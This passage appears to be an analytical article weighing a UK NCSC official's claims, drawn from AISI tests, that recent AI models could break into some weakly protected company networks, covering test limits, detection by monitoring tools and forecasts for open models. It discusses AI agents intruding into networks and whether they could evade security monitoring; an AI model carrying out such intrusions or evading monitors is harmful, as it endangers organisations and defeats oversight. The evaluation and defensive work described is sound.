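Haigh's main inference in the post, as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), was that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of UK company networks. The NCSC thought this particularly true of networks that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic protections, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding standard for important services.

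A model that can get through a carefully designed network can probably get through a badly designed one. Applying this to real systems also requires evidence that many real networks are weaker than the one tested, which the test can't provide. For this, Help Net Security reports, Haigh relied on the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters. That is a reasonable source, since the agency deals with hundreds of incidents a year.

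Zero Energy doesn't show that the models can get in from outside on their own, as Haigh thought they might, because they started with access to internal services. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the real companies that models entered during tests. Those cases mostly involved exposed passwords and other simple mistakes, which are more common in the poorly protected organisations Haigh had in mind. His claim about "a proportion" is therefore fair, and he was right not to give a number.

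He also warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as adding that they don't "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team." The results support neither conclusion because AISI used one network and no security team.

According to KBY Technologies, he did say that such attacks would probably be detectable. The test provides little support for this, since nobody was trying to detect the models. AISI's test of its own cloud platform provides some support, since one of two monitoring products flagged some of an agent's activity. Detection helps only if someone acts on it before the attack is over.

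AISI had been similarly careful in April, when it limited its claim about Claude Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks. The Record quotes AISI as saying the model was "at least capable" of attacking them, wording that allows for the limits on the model's budget and tools.

Haigh told organisations to take unnecessary services off the internet, fix flaws within hours and replace systems that they can't patch or monitor. These steps make entry harder and detection quicker. Entry and detection are the two most uncertain stages in the worked example, but the steps would be worth taking whether a company's risk from one attempt was 1% or 38%. He also advised treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

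Haigh's forecast about open models is less certain. AISI estimates that models anyone can download are four to six months behind the best ones, so Haigh concluded that abilities comparable to Astra's would probably reach open models during 2027. However, the size of the gap depends on the test, and GLM-5.2 was further behind on The Last Ones than on small tasks. If open models generally lag further on long attacks, the four-to-six-month estimate is too short for the ability that Zero Energy measured. The forecast would still be right if the lag were a full year, because GPT-6 Astra was close to release at the start of September 2026.
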